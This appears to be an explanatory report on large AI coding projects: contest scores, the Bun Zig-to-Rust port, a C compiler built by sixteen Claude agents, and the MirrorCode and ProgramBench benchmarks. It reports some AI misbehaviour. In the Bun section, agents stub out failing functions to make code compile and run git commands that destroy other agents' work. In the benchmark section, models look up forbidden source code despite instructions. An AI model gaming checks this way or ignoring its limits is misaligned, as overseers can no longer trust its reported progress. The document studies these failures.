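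Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, at average costs of $5.31 and $6.50 per test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%. Half of the models scored below about 53%, and the weakest scored 2%. Many models found the 2026 problems the hardest of the three sets, which could reflect contamination of the older problems or harder problems that year. The two leaders did not score lower on them. But 18 problems is a small sample, and a model that fully solves 85% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 18.

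These results also weaken the complaint that AI systems win contests only by using enormous amounts of computing. The complaint was fair for NVIDIA's run, which Ficek and colleagues say was not an equal-resource comparison with people. But two months later, two commercially available models could get full marks on the same problems for a few dollars, without using any of the 50 scored submissions that contestants get.

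### Does contest skill carry over to other programming?

Contest problems are new instances of familiar types, as Liu's comparison with chess suggests. The solution to Problem C, for example, combines the minimax theorem, dynamic programming and ternary search, all of which are in textbooks. The effect of training is also consistent with this, as Nemotron-3-Nano went from solving 17% of the ICPC problems to 51% after training on thousands of old contest problems. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

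The usual reply is that human contestants also recombine known techniques, and that choosing the right combination is the hard part. This is convincing up to a point. The students in Baku had trained for years on old problems and still didn't find the combination that solves Problem C. OpenAI's ICPC result also came from general-purpose models, although their training data may have included many old contest problems. A contest win is therefore strong evidence that a system can find and carry out an unfamiliar combination of known methods, but only weak evidence that it could invent a new method.

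A more serious limitation is that the problems are short and fully specified. A contest program seldom runs to more than a few hundred lines, whereas Bun had over half a million. The problem statement gives the program's exact task, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. *InteractBench* (2026) tests models on problems where part of the input is hidden and the program must use queries to get it, but the statement still gives the rules for those queries. The heuristic finals are longer and have no known best answer, but contestants can use an exact scoring rule to check whether a change is an improvement. Success at contests can't show that an agent would keep a large program consistent over weeks or work out what a customer with a vague request wants.

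Companies also choose which contests to enter and which results to announce. NVIDIA could have kept quiet about its unsupervised run if the system had done badly. Selective reporting is harder at AtCoder's public finals, where everyone could see OpenAI lose in 2025 and struggle with two problems in 2026. A company also can't repeat a live contest until it wins, although several companies may try and only the successful ones report their results. Vals AI's test avoids selective reporting for released models, because an outsider chose the problems and published the low scores along with the high ones.

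## Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Translating Bun was the kind of job that programming contests leave out. It involved more than half a million lines of code. Other companies' products depend on that code, and a team has to keep changing it after the translation. Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for release. Sumner, who wrote the first version alone in a year, says it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month.

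Sumner has a stake in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic now sells. But he describes the false starts as well as the successes, and outsiders can check much of his account because Bun's code and change history are public.

### Why the team changed languages

Zig programmers must write code to release memory that the program no longer needs. If the program releases memory too early, it may crash or read the wrong data. If it never releases the memory, it slowly uses up the computer's supply. Bun is especially prone to these mistakes because it combines Zig's manual memory management with JavaScript's automatic memory management, and both must track correctly what the other is still using. Sumner lists more than ten bugs, mostly of this sort, that the team fixed in a single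 release.

Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects many programs that would misuse memory and adds most of the clean-up code itself. Programmers can get around some of these checks by marking code as "unsafe", which they often have to do to call code written in another language.

Sumner decided to translate everything at once, almost line by line, so that the new program would behave like the old one and the team would still recognise it. He left making it look like ordinary Rust for later. He planned to spend a week finding out whether the model could do the translation, and at first he didn't expect it to work.

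### Preparing and writing the code

Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes the guide as a 600-line file of detailed rules, such as which standard Rust features the agents must not use.

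The guide didn't specify how long each piece of memory had to remain valid, which Rust programmers call its lifetime. Rust code often has to specify lifetimes, which Zig code seldom does, so agents went through the fields of every data structure in Bun, traced how the program used them, and recorded proposed lifetimes in a table. Two other agents reviewed each proposal, and Sumner read the results.

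Sumner then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. Each reviewer was a separate copy of Claude that saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner says he kept the reviewers separate from the writer because an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a human author is.

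The reviewers caught one bug that shows why compiling wasn't enough. Some of the new code called an outside C library to close a connection. The library closes the connection a moment after the call, but Rust freed the connection's memory as soon as the function finished. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The compiler accepted this code because it doesn't check what a C library will do later.

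The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, and some used commands in the version-control program Git that set aside or discard every unsaved change, including other agents' work. Sumner had the instructions changed to ban those commands. He also divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents each, so about 64 agents worked at once. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

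### Errors as a list of jobs

The Zig program was a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages because Rust compiles faster that way, but Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between packages. After the agents removed these dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

The agents used these errors as a to-do list. For each package, the workflow ran the compiler's checks once and saved the errors, grouped by source file. One agent fixed the errors in each group, two reviewed the fixes and another applied the reviewers' corrections. According to Gergely, this process ran from midnight to 11:30 in the morning, partly while Sumner's team slept.

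Early in this stage, some agents that had been told to get every package to compile replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, which have the right names but don't do the work. Agents also wrote long comments defending questionable workarounds. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

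Once Bun compiled, it crashed as soon as it started. The agents worked through the crashes command by command and then through the failing tests. Some of those tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, so Sumner had to limit the resources each one could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

When the tests first ran on the project's test servers, 972 files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. On May 14, 2026, 11 days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main version. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests and makes about 1.39 million checks, or assertions.

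The work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Most of the 78.6 billion tokens were text the agents had already read, which Anthropic charges less to process again. The models generated 690 million tokens.

Human guidance is harder to measure. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's analysis of the project's history, uses the time zone recorded with each saved change to attribute 6,667 changes to automated agents and 88, or about 1.3%, to Sumner's own computer. That percentage understates his part, because he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having their instructions revised, and little of that work was recorded under his name. He also chose the method and knew the original program better than anyone.

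### The same expression with a different meaning

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The team has fixed all of them. The test suite evidently missed these bugs, since he merged the code only after every test had passed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion inside the program itself, a line that stops the program if something that should be true is false. In simplified form, the two versions were:

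```
Zig:   assert(add_file(f) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)
```

Both lines appear to add a file to a list and check that it is in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program must work out the value in the brackets, which adds the file, before calling the function. Rust's `debug_assert!` is an instruction to the compiler, which keeps the line in debug builds, used by developers for testing, but leaves out the whole line in the release builds that users receive, to save time.

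| | Zig version | Rust version |
|---|---|---|
| Debug build | Adds the file | Adds the file |
| Release build | Adds the file | Does not add the file |

Bun used the list to decide which parts of a web page to refresh when a developer edited the source code. Without the entry, refreshing failed in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. A developer could not have reproduced the fault in a debug build. The safe translation adds the file and stores the result on one line, then checks the stored value on the next.

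Another regression came from an agent's unfinished work. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the agent had left a temporary block size of 64 entries in place of the original 2,048. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code, which could write just past the end of a list. The Rust version checked for this and stopped with an error, but the Zig version had no such check on macOS and Linux.

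### Why the translation was easy to check

The agents had a complete Zig program that already did what the Rust version was supposed to do, whereas programmers often have to work that out as they write. Whenever the correct behaviour was in doubt, an agent could look at the Zig code, and a reviewer could compare the two versions.

The tests were just as useful. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun can run, so the same files could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Tests that call a program's internal functions directly would have needed translating too, and a mistake in a translated test could hide a mistake in the program.

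The agents could read these tests and kept working until the code passed them, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But with over a million assertions, it would have been hard to write code that handled only the tested cases, and the reviewers also compared the code with the original.

Some programmers therefore regard the achievement as less impressive than it sounds. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, disagrees, arguing that the important discovery is how much AI can do once people build a system to check its work and direct it properly. Dix is right about the practical value, because many companies have old programs they would like to move to another language. But the result is much weaker evidence of how well agents can do at [writing a program without source code to copy](#), where they also have to design the program.

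### From the merge to the stable release

The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. The team released the first stable version in Rust, Bun 1.4, 14 weeks later, on August 20. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical essay that Piirainen, a Bun user, wrote just before the release, lists a series of missed dates, starting with a promise of July 7. Not all of the delay was due to the translation, since the team was also adding many features. But anyone planning a similar project should expect months of work after the tests pass, and the $165,000 doesn't include that work.

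During those months the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Sumner reports that the fuzzing ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes.

Other people's use of the program has served as a kind of held-out test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the Rust version on June 17, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code.

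The database company Prisma tested a preview of the Rust version against two faults that had affected its own service. In one test, the Zig version used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed at or below roughly 118 megabytes for 4,096 repetitions. In the other, database connections reliably locked up after a pause in the Zig version but recovered in the Rust version. These results are more independent than Anthropic's, though they cover only two faults.

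The release notes for *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) list over 2,900 fixed issues. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) lists 202 more in September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. These totals can't show whether the translation made Bun more or less reliable, because they mix old bugs, any new ones from the translation, and problems with later features.

### Were the tests enough?

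The sharpest criticism came from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley has an interest too, because Bun was Zig's best-known project and left after a long dispute about the quality of its code. He still accepts that the translation succeeded, and admits he hadn't thought the technology was ready for it.

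The test suite only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version, including any bugs. It couldn't fully establish that, as the 19 regressions show. Agents also reviewed every change, and Sumner read many of the Rust files alongside their Zig originals, though no person could have read a million lines closely in 11 days.

### How much safer is the new code?

Piirainen argues that the amount of unsafe code undermines the reason for the rewrite. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or roughly 4%, were inside unsafe blocks. Sumner, writing a month before Piirainen, noted that 78% of those blocks were a single line, often a call to a C library, and expected the share of unsafe code to fall as the team tidied up the code. A programmer looking for a memory error in the Rust version can start with the unsafe blocks, whereas Zig doesn't separate safe code from unsafe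 code.

However, the percentage makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. About a fifth of Bun was already in C++, and Bun relies on a JavaScript engine whose rules Rust's compiler doesn't enforce. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), an essay that supports the rewrite and draws on analysis by Claude and GPT models, stresses that Rust's guarantees stop at the boundary with this code. The connection bug that the reviewers caught was at that boundary.

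Some of the improvement seems to come from Rust. In Sumner's test, which built the same project 2,000 times in one process, the Zig version reached 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version reached 609. The team had tried to fix the memory leak in Zig but hadn't merged the change, partly because Zig's lack of automatic clean-up made it hard to be confident the fix was right.

The case is weaker for size and speed. Sumner measured speed gains of 2% to 5% and credits a technique that optimises Rust and C++ code together when the compiler assembles the final program. Kelley points out that Zig has long supported this kind of optimisation, and that much of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate work the team could have done in Zig. The release figures fit his view. Bun 1.4 is 13% smaller than its predecessor on ordinary Linux computers but about one megabyte larger on Macs. Its developers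 attribute the savings in memory and processor use largely to changes in how Bun manages memory rather than to Rust.

### Can people maintain it?

Sumner says that the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig code and that anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. But a commenter in a forum thread about Kelley's essay, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced normal Rust code by now, whereas Bun's team still has to turn its code into normal Rust.

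Piirainen worries more about how much of the project people still follow. In the month before the release, one bot made about 15,800 changes and Sumner made 790, while more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision. The team has kept developing the code since then, adding a new web protocol and a type checker, which finds certain mistakes in TypeScript programs before they run. It will take longer to find out whether people can maintain the code with less help from agents.

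### The estimate of a year for three engineers

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. Nobody tested this, and [developers' estimates of time saved](#) are often unreliable.

The conclusion about cost doesn't depend much on the exact figure, though. Gergely compares $165,000 to a software engineer's base salary for one year at a mid-tier US company. If the work had needed one engineer for a year instead of three, the two methods would have cost about the same, and the agents would still have finished the first version much sooner.

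A better objection is that the team would not otherwise have rewritten Bun by hand. Sumner says it would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. It could also have reorganised the Zig code to make such bugs rarer, perhaps with the same agents' help. *The Bun in Rust Response* notes that nobody knows whether that would have been cheaper.

### GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime

GitHub has also reported a translation of similar size, moving its Copilot runtime, the scaffold behind its programming agents, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub led the work, mostly using GitHub's own agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite this large was not affordable before agents. GitHub sells Copilot, so, like Anthropic, it has a commercial interest in reporting success.

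Toub's team replaced the program piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes 128 sets of changes, made with automated tests and human review while GitHub kept releasing new versions. The old and new parts could run together because an interface let JavaScript and Rust code call each other. Sumner had rejected gradual replacement for Bun because it requires temporary connecting code, but it lets users try each piece before the next one arrives.

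| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | About 1 million lines added by the merge | More than 800,000 lines |
| Method | Everything at once | Piece by piece |
| Time | 11 days to the merge, then 14 weeks to a stable release | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Developer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

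The estimate for GitHub is Toub's, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026). Although the headline figure for Bun is 11 days, the two projects took about the same time from the first day to a stable release.

GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. In GitHub's own tests, the Rust version was 3 to 6 times as fast as the original when run as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside the program that uses it. Running it inside that program is still optional.

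### How often do such translations succeed?

Two successes at different companies are better evidence than one, since they show that the method doesn't depend on Bun's code or on Sumner. But we can't work out a success rate from them, because other teams may have tried similar projects, given up and published nothing.

Gergely thinks a team will more likely than not succeed if it has a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing the outcome. This is an informed guess, and many older programs don't have such a thorough test suite.

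CRUST-Bench (Khatry et al., 2025) tests whether models can translate 100 C projects into safe Rust, given a Rust interface and tests for each project. The best model solved 15 of the 100 with a single attempt at each. The models tested are now well over a year old, so this result can't be used to estimate how well current agents would do. The tasks also differ from the Bun port. They are easier in that the C projects are far smaller, but harder in that the translation must be in safe Rust, whereas Sumner accepted thousands of unsafe blocks to stay close to the original code.

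## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Unlike the agents that translated Bun, they had no original program to consult when they were unsure what the new one should do. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust and could build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

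Carlini works for Anthropic and wanted to find out what its models could just barely do. Anthropic published the code and its full history, so several compiler experts have been able to examine it.

### What a compiler does

A processor can only carry out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. A compiler translates human-readable code into these instructions. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outsider's test of the new compiler, divides the job into four stages. A preprocessor inserts the other files the program refers to. The compiler proper analyzes the code and translates it into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler converts the assembly language into bytes, and a linker joins the resulting files into one program, so that code in one file can use functions and data in the others.

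C has few features but many special cases. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, quotes George Necula on the difficulty this causes. Necula expected to spend two weeks on a program that reads C, but he was still fixing bugs a year later.

The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, including assembly language and complicated instructions for the linker. It also uses additions to C from GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987. *CCC vs GCC* built a version of the kernel with 2,844 C files. Even if a compiler gets through all of them without reporting an error, one wrong translation can stop the computer from starting. But a successful start only tests the code that runs during start-up.

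### How the agents divided the work

Carlini ran each agent in a simple loop. Each had its own isolated environment and copy of the code, and when it finished a session, the loop started another with the same instructions. There were nearly 2,000 sessions in total. A new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress.

No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the agent that made it picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted the text file. A few agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

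Dividing the work among the agents went well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got around this by using GCC as a reference. He wrote a test program that had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the combined kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the test program could give some of the new compiler's files back to GCC and try again. Halving the number of files that might be at fault each time would find one bad file among 2,844 in at most 12 rounds. Each agent could test a different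 selection of files, so the agents could fix different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

### How much a person contributed

A person wrote only one paragraph of Anthropic's *CCC*, the description published with the code. According to that paragraph, Claude wrote all the code and the rest of the documentation, while a human wrote test cases but never worked with Claude interactively to fix bugs. It also warns readers not to use the compiler because nobody has validated it.

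But Carlini did a lot of other work, mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites for compilers, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, watched what the agents got wrong and designed new tests to catch those mistakes. He kept the tests' output short so that it wouldn't fill up the model's context. The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built an automatic check to block changes that did this.

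He also made some of the design decisions, such as the general form the compiler should use to represent a program while optimising it. "Without human intervention" is therefore accurate only for the writing of the code. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer had to find a way forward when all 16 agents got stuck. Without the GCC comparison, the agents might never have got the kernel to work.

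### What the compiler could do

Carlini reports that the compiler built a working Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also built large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

Carlini is open about the compiler's limits. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC had to compile this part. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, because the agents' own were still unreliable. The agents later finished theirs, and *CCC* lists them as the default. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems, but the agents' changes frequently broke working features. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what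 Opus 4.6 could do.

Outsiders soon found more problems. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't build the "Hello world" example in its own instructions on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, because it looked for some standard files in the wrong places. In *CCC vs GCC*, the compiler translated all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. An outsider following the published instructions therefore couldn't repeat the main achievement that week. This doesn't refute Carlini's result, since the kernel's settings may have been different and the agents were still changing the compiler.

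Carlini also says that the compiled programs run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. *CCC vs GCC* ran 42 operations in the database SQLite, which took 10 seconds when GCC compiled SQLite without optimisation and over two hours when the new compiler did. That is the most quotable figure for the slowdown, but it is misleading because a single query took 7,432 seconds, almost all of the two hours.

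*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to code that constantly moves values between memory and the processor's registers, its small, fast stores. It estimates that this and related effects make each step roughly ten times slower. That would make the whole query only about ten times slower, however many steps it took, so it can't explain a query that ran 158,000 times slower. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for the billion steps that the explanation assumes. GCC's version probably used a shortcut, such as a temporary index, that CCC's version missed because of a bug.

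The gap is much smaller on other programs. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran measured a simulator compiled with Claude's compiler. It ran 12% faster than the version GCC compiled without optimisation and 2.76 times slower than the version GCC compiled with optimisation. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found an average performance loss of more than 70% on eight standard benchmark programs. One of the eight consistently crashed on an ARM processor.

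### Tests that the agents had not seen

Regehr's group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to find miscompilations, where the compiler reports no error but the compiled program behaves wrongly. In a first round of tests that Regehr cites, the agents' compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Many of the bugs involved signed and unsigned numbers. C's ordinary unsigned numbers can't be negative, so a result of −8 wraps around to 4,294,967,288. The compiler sometimes treated that result as −8, so a program that checked whether it was greater than zero would get the wrong answer.

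Regehr cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new programs from each tool. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such programs is probably below about one in 67,000. However, neither tool covers all of C, and Regehr expects more bugs in the parts they leave out.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, the main alternative to GCC, argues that several design choices served to pass the tests and that the compiler won't work well far beyond them. The first round of random tests supports him. But Regehr points out that the design could have been too specialised for any small set of repairs to help, and 11 repairs were enough for these tools. He still thinks that a serious compiler wouldn't have such basic bugs, and that people who work on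 serious compilers wouldn't find this one useful even as a prototype.

Testing with random valid programs also can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by the compiler writer Derek Jones, found that this compiler misses many errors that the C standard requires a compiler to report, such as two functions with the same name. Jones suspects the cause is the training data, which is mostly code that compiles and so contains few such errors.

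### Did the agents copy existing compilers?

The agents had no internet access, and their compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library. Carlini therefore calls it a "clean-room implementation". A software maintainer quoted by Willison explains that a clean room traditionally keeps people who know the original strictly apart from those who write the new version. A model trained on public compilers can't meet that condition. The agents may also have had access to a compiler's source code while they worked, because *CCC* lists TCC, a small C compiler, among the programs successfully built.

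Lattner has no doubt that GCC and LLVM were in the training data, and says that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. The agents' compiler uses LLVM's names for some instructions and processing steps. Jones also suspected copying at first, but found no matches elsewhere for a selection of the code's comments. The two findings are compatible, because a text search can detect copied wording but not a design rewritten in another language.

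Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticise the model for learning from earlier compilers, because he learned from GCC himself when he built LLVM's C compiler. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the task newer. The faults in the agents' compiler are better evidence against copying. A close translation of GCC would have produced much faster programs and wouldn't have had the bugs that Regehr found. Jones noticed that the compiler's code for avoiding repeated calculations had no effect on the programs he tested, which also looks more like an incomplete reconstruction than a copy.

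The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents given excellent tests can rebuild a large, well-known kind of program from general knowledge. Lattner calls the result a "competent textbook implementation" and sees nothing new in it.

### The same project for successive models

Carlini had given the compiler project to every generation of Claude 4 models. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a compiler that worked. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel.

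This is better evidence than a single success because Carlini chose the task before he knew how Opus 4.6 would do, and he reported the weaker results too. The series also shows roughly when the ability appeared.

The project still falls short of a benchmark. Carlini gives no common score and doesn't say how many times each model tried, how much he spent on earlier models, or whether they all used the same scaffold. If he wrote the GCC comparison only for Opus 4.6, some of the improvement over earlier models is due to his work. All the models come from one company, and one project can't give a success rate for large programs in general, which is why some benchmarks have models write many whole programs. The project is also less useful for testing future models now that the compiler is public.

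Carlini doesn't appear to have published a rerun with a later Claude model. The closest thing to one is *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, in which a much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote a C compiler in Rust. The scaffold gives each agent one part of the code, and a supervising agent reviews that agent's changes before accepting them. People wrote the specification, supplied the test suites, set milestones and started each of the two phases.

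| | Carlini's experiment | Huang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 recorded |
| Time | Two weeks | 123 hours |
| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Rust code | About 100,000 lines | 219,676 lines |
| Processor families | x86, ARM, RISC-V | x86 |
| Largest program reported | Linux kernel | SQLite |

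The second compiler passed all 220 cases in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another. It handled 61 of 100 random Csmith programs correctly at first, and 93 after repairs. The other seven ran out of time, as they also did with LLVM's compiler. But Huang and colleagues reused the same 100 programs after the repairs, so the 93% doesn't come from held-out tests, unlike the results of Regehr's overnight runs. They also didn't try the Linux kernel, so the 450-fold difference in cost isn't a fall in the price of the same work. The experiment does show that building a C compiler successfully doesn't require Anthropic's models or Carlini's scaffold.

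A smaller project needed even less human input. In Massively Parallel Procrastination's *I vibe-coded a C compiler that can build SQLite*, a developer describes typing a one-sentence request for a C compiler into a phone at bedtime. The agent wrote a compiler for a single type of processor.

A fairer comparison between models would give them all the same instructions, budget and tests. *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026) did this for a related task, writing a program that runs JavaScript. Each model had eight hours, plus one to finish up, and no human help. The score was the share of 91,280 official test cases that the finished program passed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.1%, Opus 4.8 88.9% and GPT-5.5 45.7%. Claude Fable 5, which ran later under the same rules, scored 97.7%. QuickJS-NG, an established JavaScript engine, scored 86.2%.

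Before Seconds_0 added a check that each test had run to the end, a program that did nothing and exited normally would have passed about 79% of the cases in this large test suite.

Each model made only one attempt under these conditions, so luck may account for some of the differences. A later round of the contest, in which agents had to speed up an existing JavaScript program, shows how much luck can matter. Seconds_0 ran that round twice and changed the instructions for only two of the eight entries. The results of the other six moved by as much as the apparent effect of the new instructions, and one moved by about twice as much. Carlini's models may vary as much between runs. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain the step from failing on every large program to building Linux, but nobody knows how often Opus 4.6 would get that far if Carlini repeated the experiment.

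## Rebuilding programs without their source code

In the first half of 2026, two benchmarks measured how often agents can write a whole program by having them rebuild many existing programs under the same rules, without seeing the source code. Their headline results look contradictory. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR. The best model solved 56% of it, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini's compiler partly inspired, tested nine models on 200 programs, and none of them fully rebuilt a single one. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model on both benchmarks.

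### What the agent gets

Both benchmarks use command-line programs, which people run by typing a command and which usually output text. The agent gets some documentation and can run the original program with any input, but it can't open the program file to see how it works. It has to work out what the program does, then design and write a new program that does the same.

A few trial runs won't reveal everything a program does. The standard Unix calendar program, for example, prints September 1752 with 11 days missing, because Britain changed calendars that month. An agent that tries only recent dates and overlooks any mention of this in the documentation will write a program that seems correct but gets that month wrong.

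MirrorCode has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and bioinformatics. Epoch AI took the tests from the programs' own test suites, from real data and from cases that language models helped to write. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, meaning hidden from the agent. The agent can see the rest and can use a tool to score its program on them at any time. It solves a task only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible and held-out.

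Yang and colleagues collected their 200 programs from GitHub through a largely automatic process. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the tests. It could read each program's source code, and it kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier ones had missed. The median program has 770 tests. The agent that rebuilds the program sees none of these tests, but its version must pass all of them.

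| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Score needed | Every test | Every test |
| Programming language | Set by the task | The agent's choice |
| Limits at release | 1 billion tokens, more for large programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Opus 4.7 at release | 56% | 0% |

Both benchmarks deny the agent internet access because the original source code is online. Yang and colleagues gave four models access, told them not to cheat, and had nine AI judges read the records. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and about 20% of the runs by two other models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks. In the interview *Benchtalks #2* (Snorkel AI, 2026), Yang describes a five-to-four split over whether a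 model was allowed to search SourceForge when the instructions had explicitly barred only GitHub.

An agent could also cheat offline by submitting a program that runs the original. MirrorCode prevents this by scoring the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

### Gotree, one test short

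MirrorCode's best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. In April, Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, had presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI can do "some weeks-long coding tasks".

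The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. Assuming a 40-hour week, it implies that the model is between 6 and 49 times as fast as the engineer. The conclusion about cost is safer, because even two weeks of work at $50 an hour would cost $4,000, or 16 times what the model cost.

However, gotree strictly counts as a failure. The best versions any model wrote passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case of a little-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, and most biologists would probably never notice the difference.

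Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. That is also true, since nobody should use a database program that loses data in one test out of 2,001. But neither the number of failed tests nor the rule that a program must pass them all can distinguish a harmless fault from a disastrous one.

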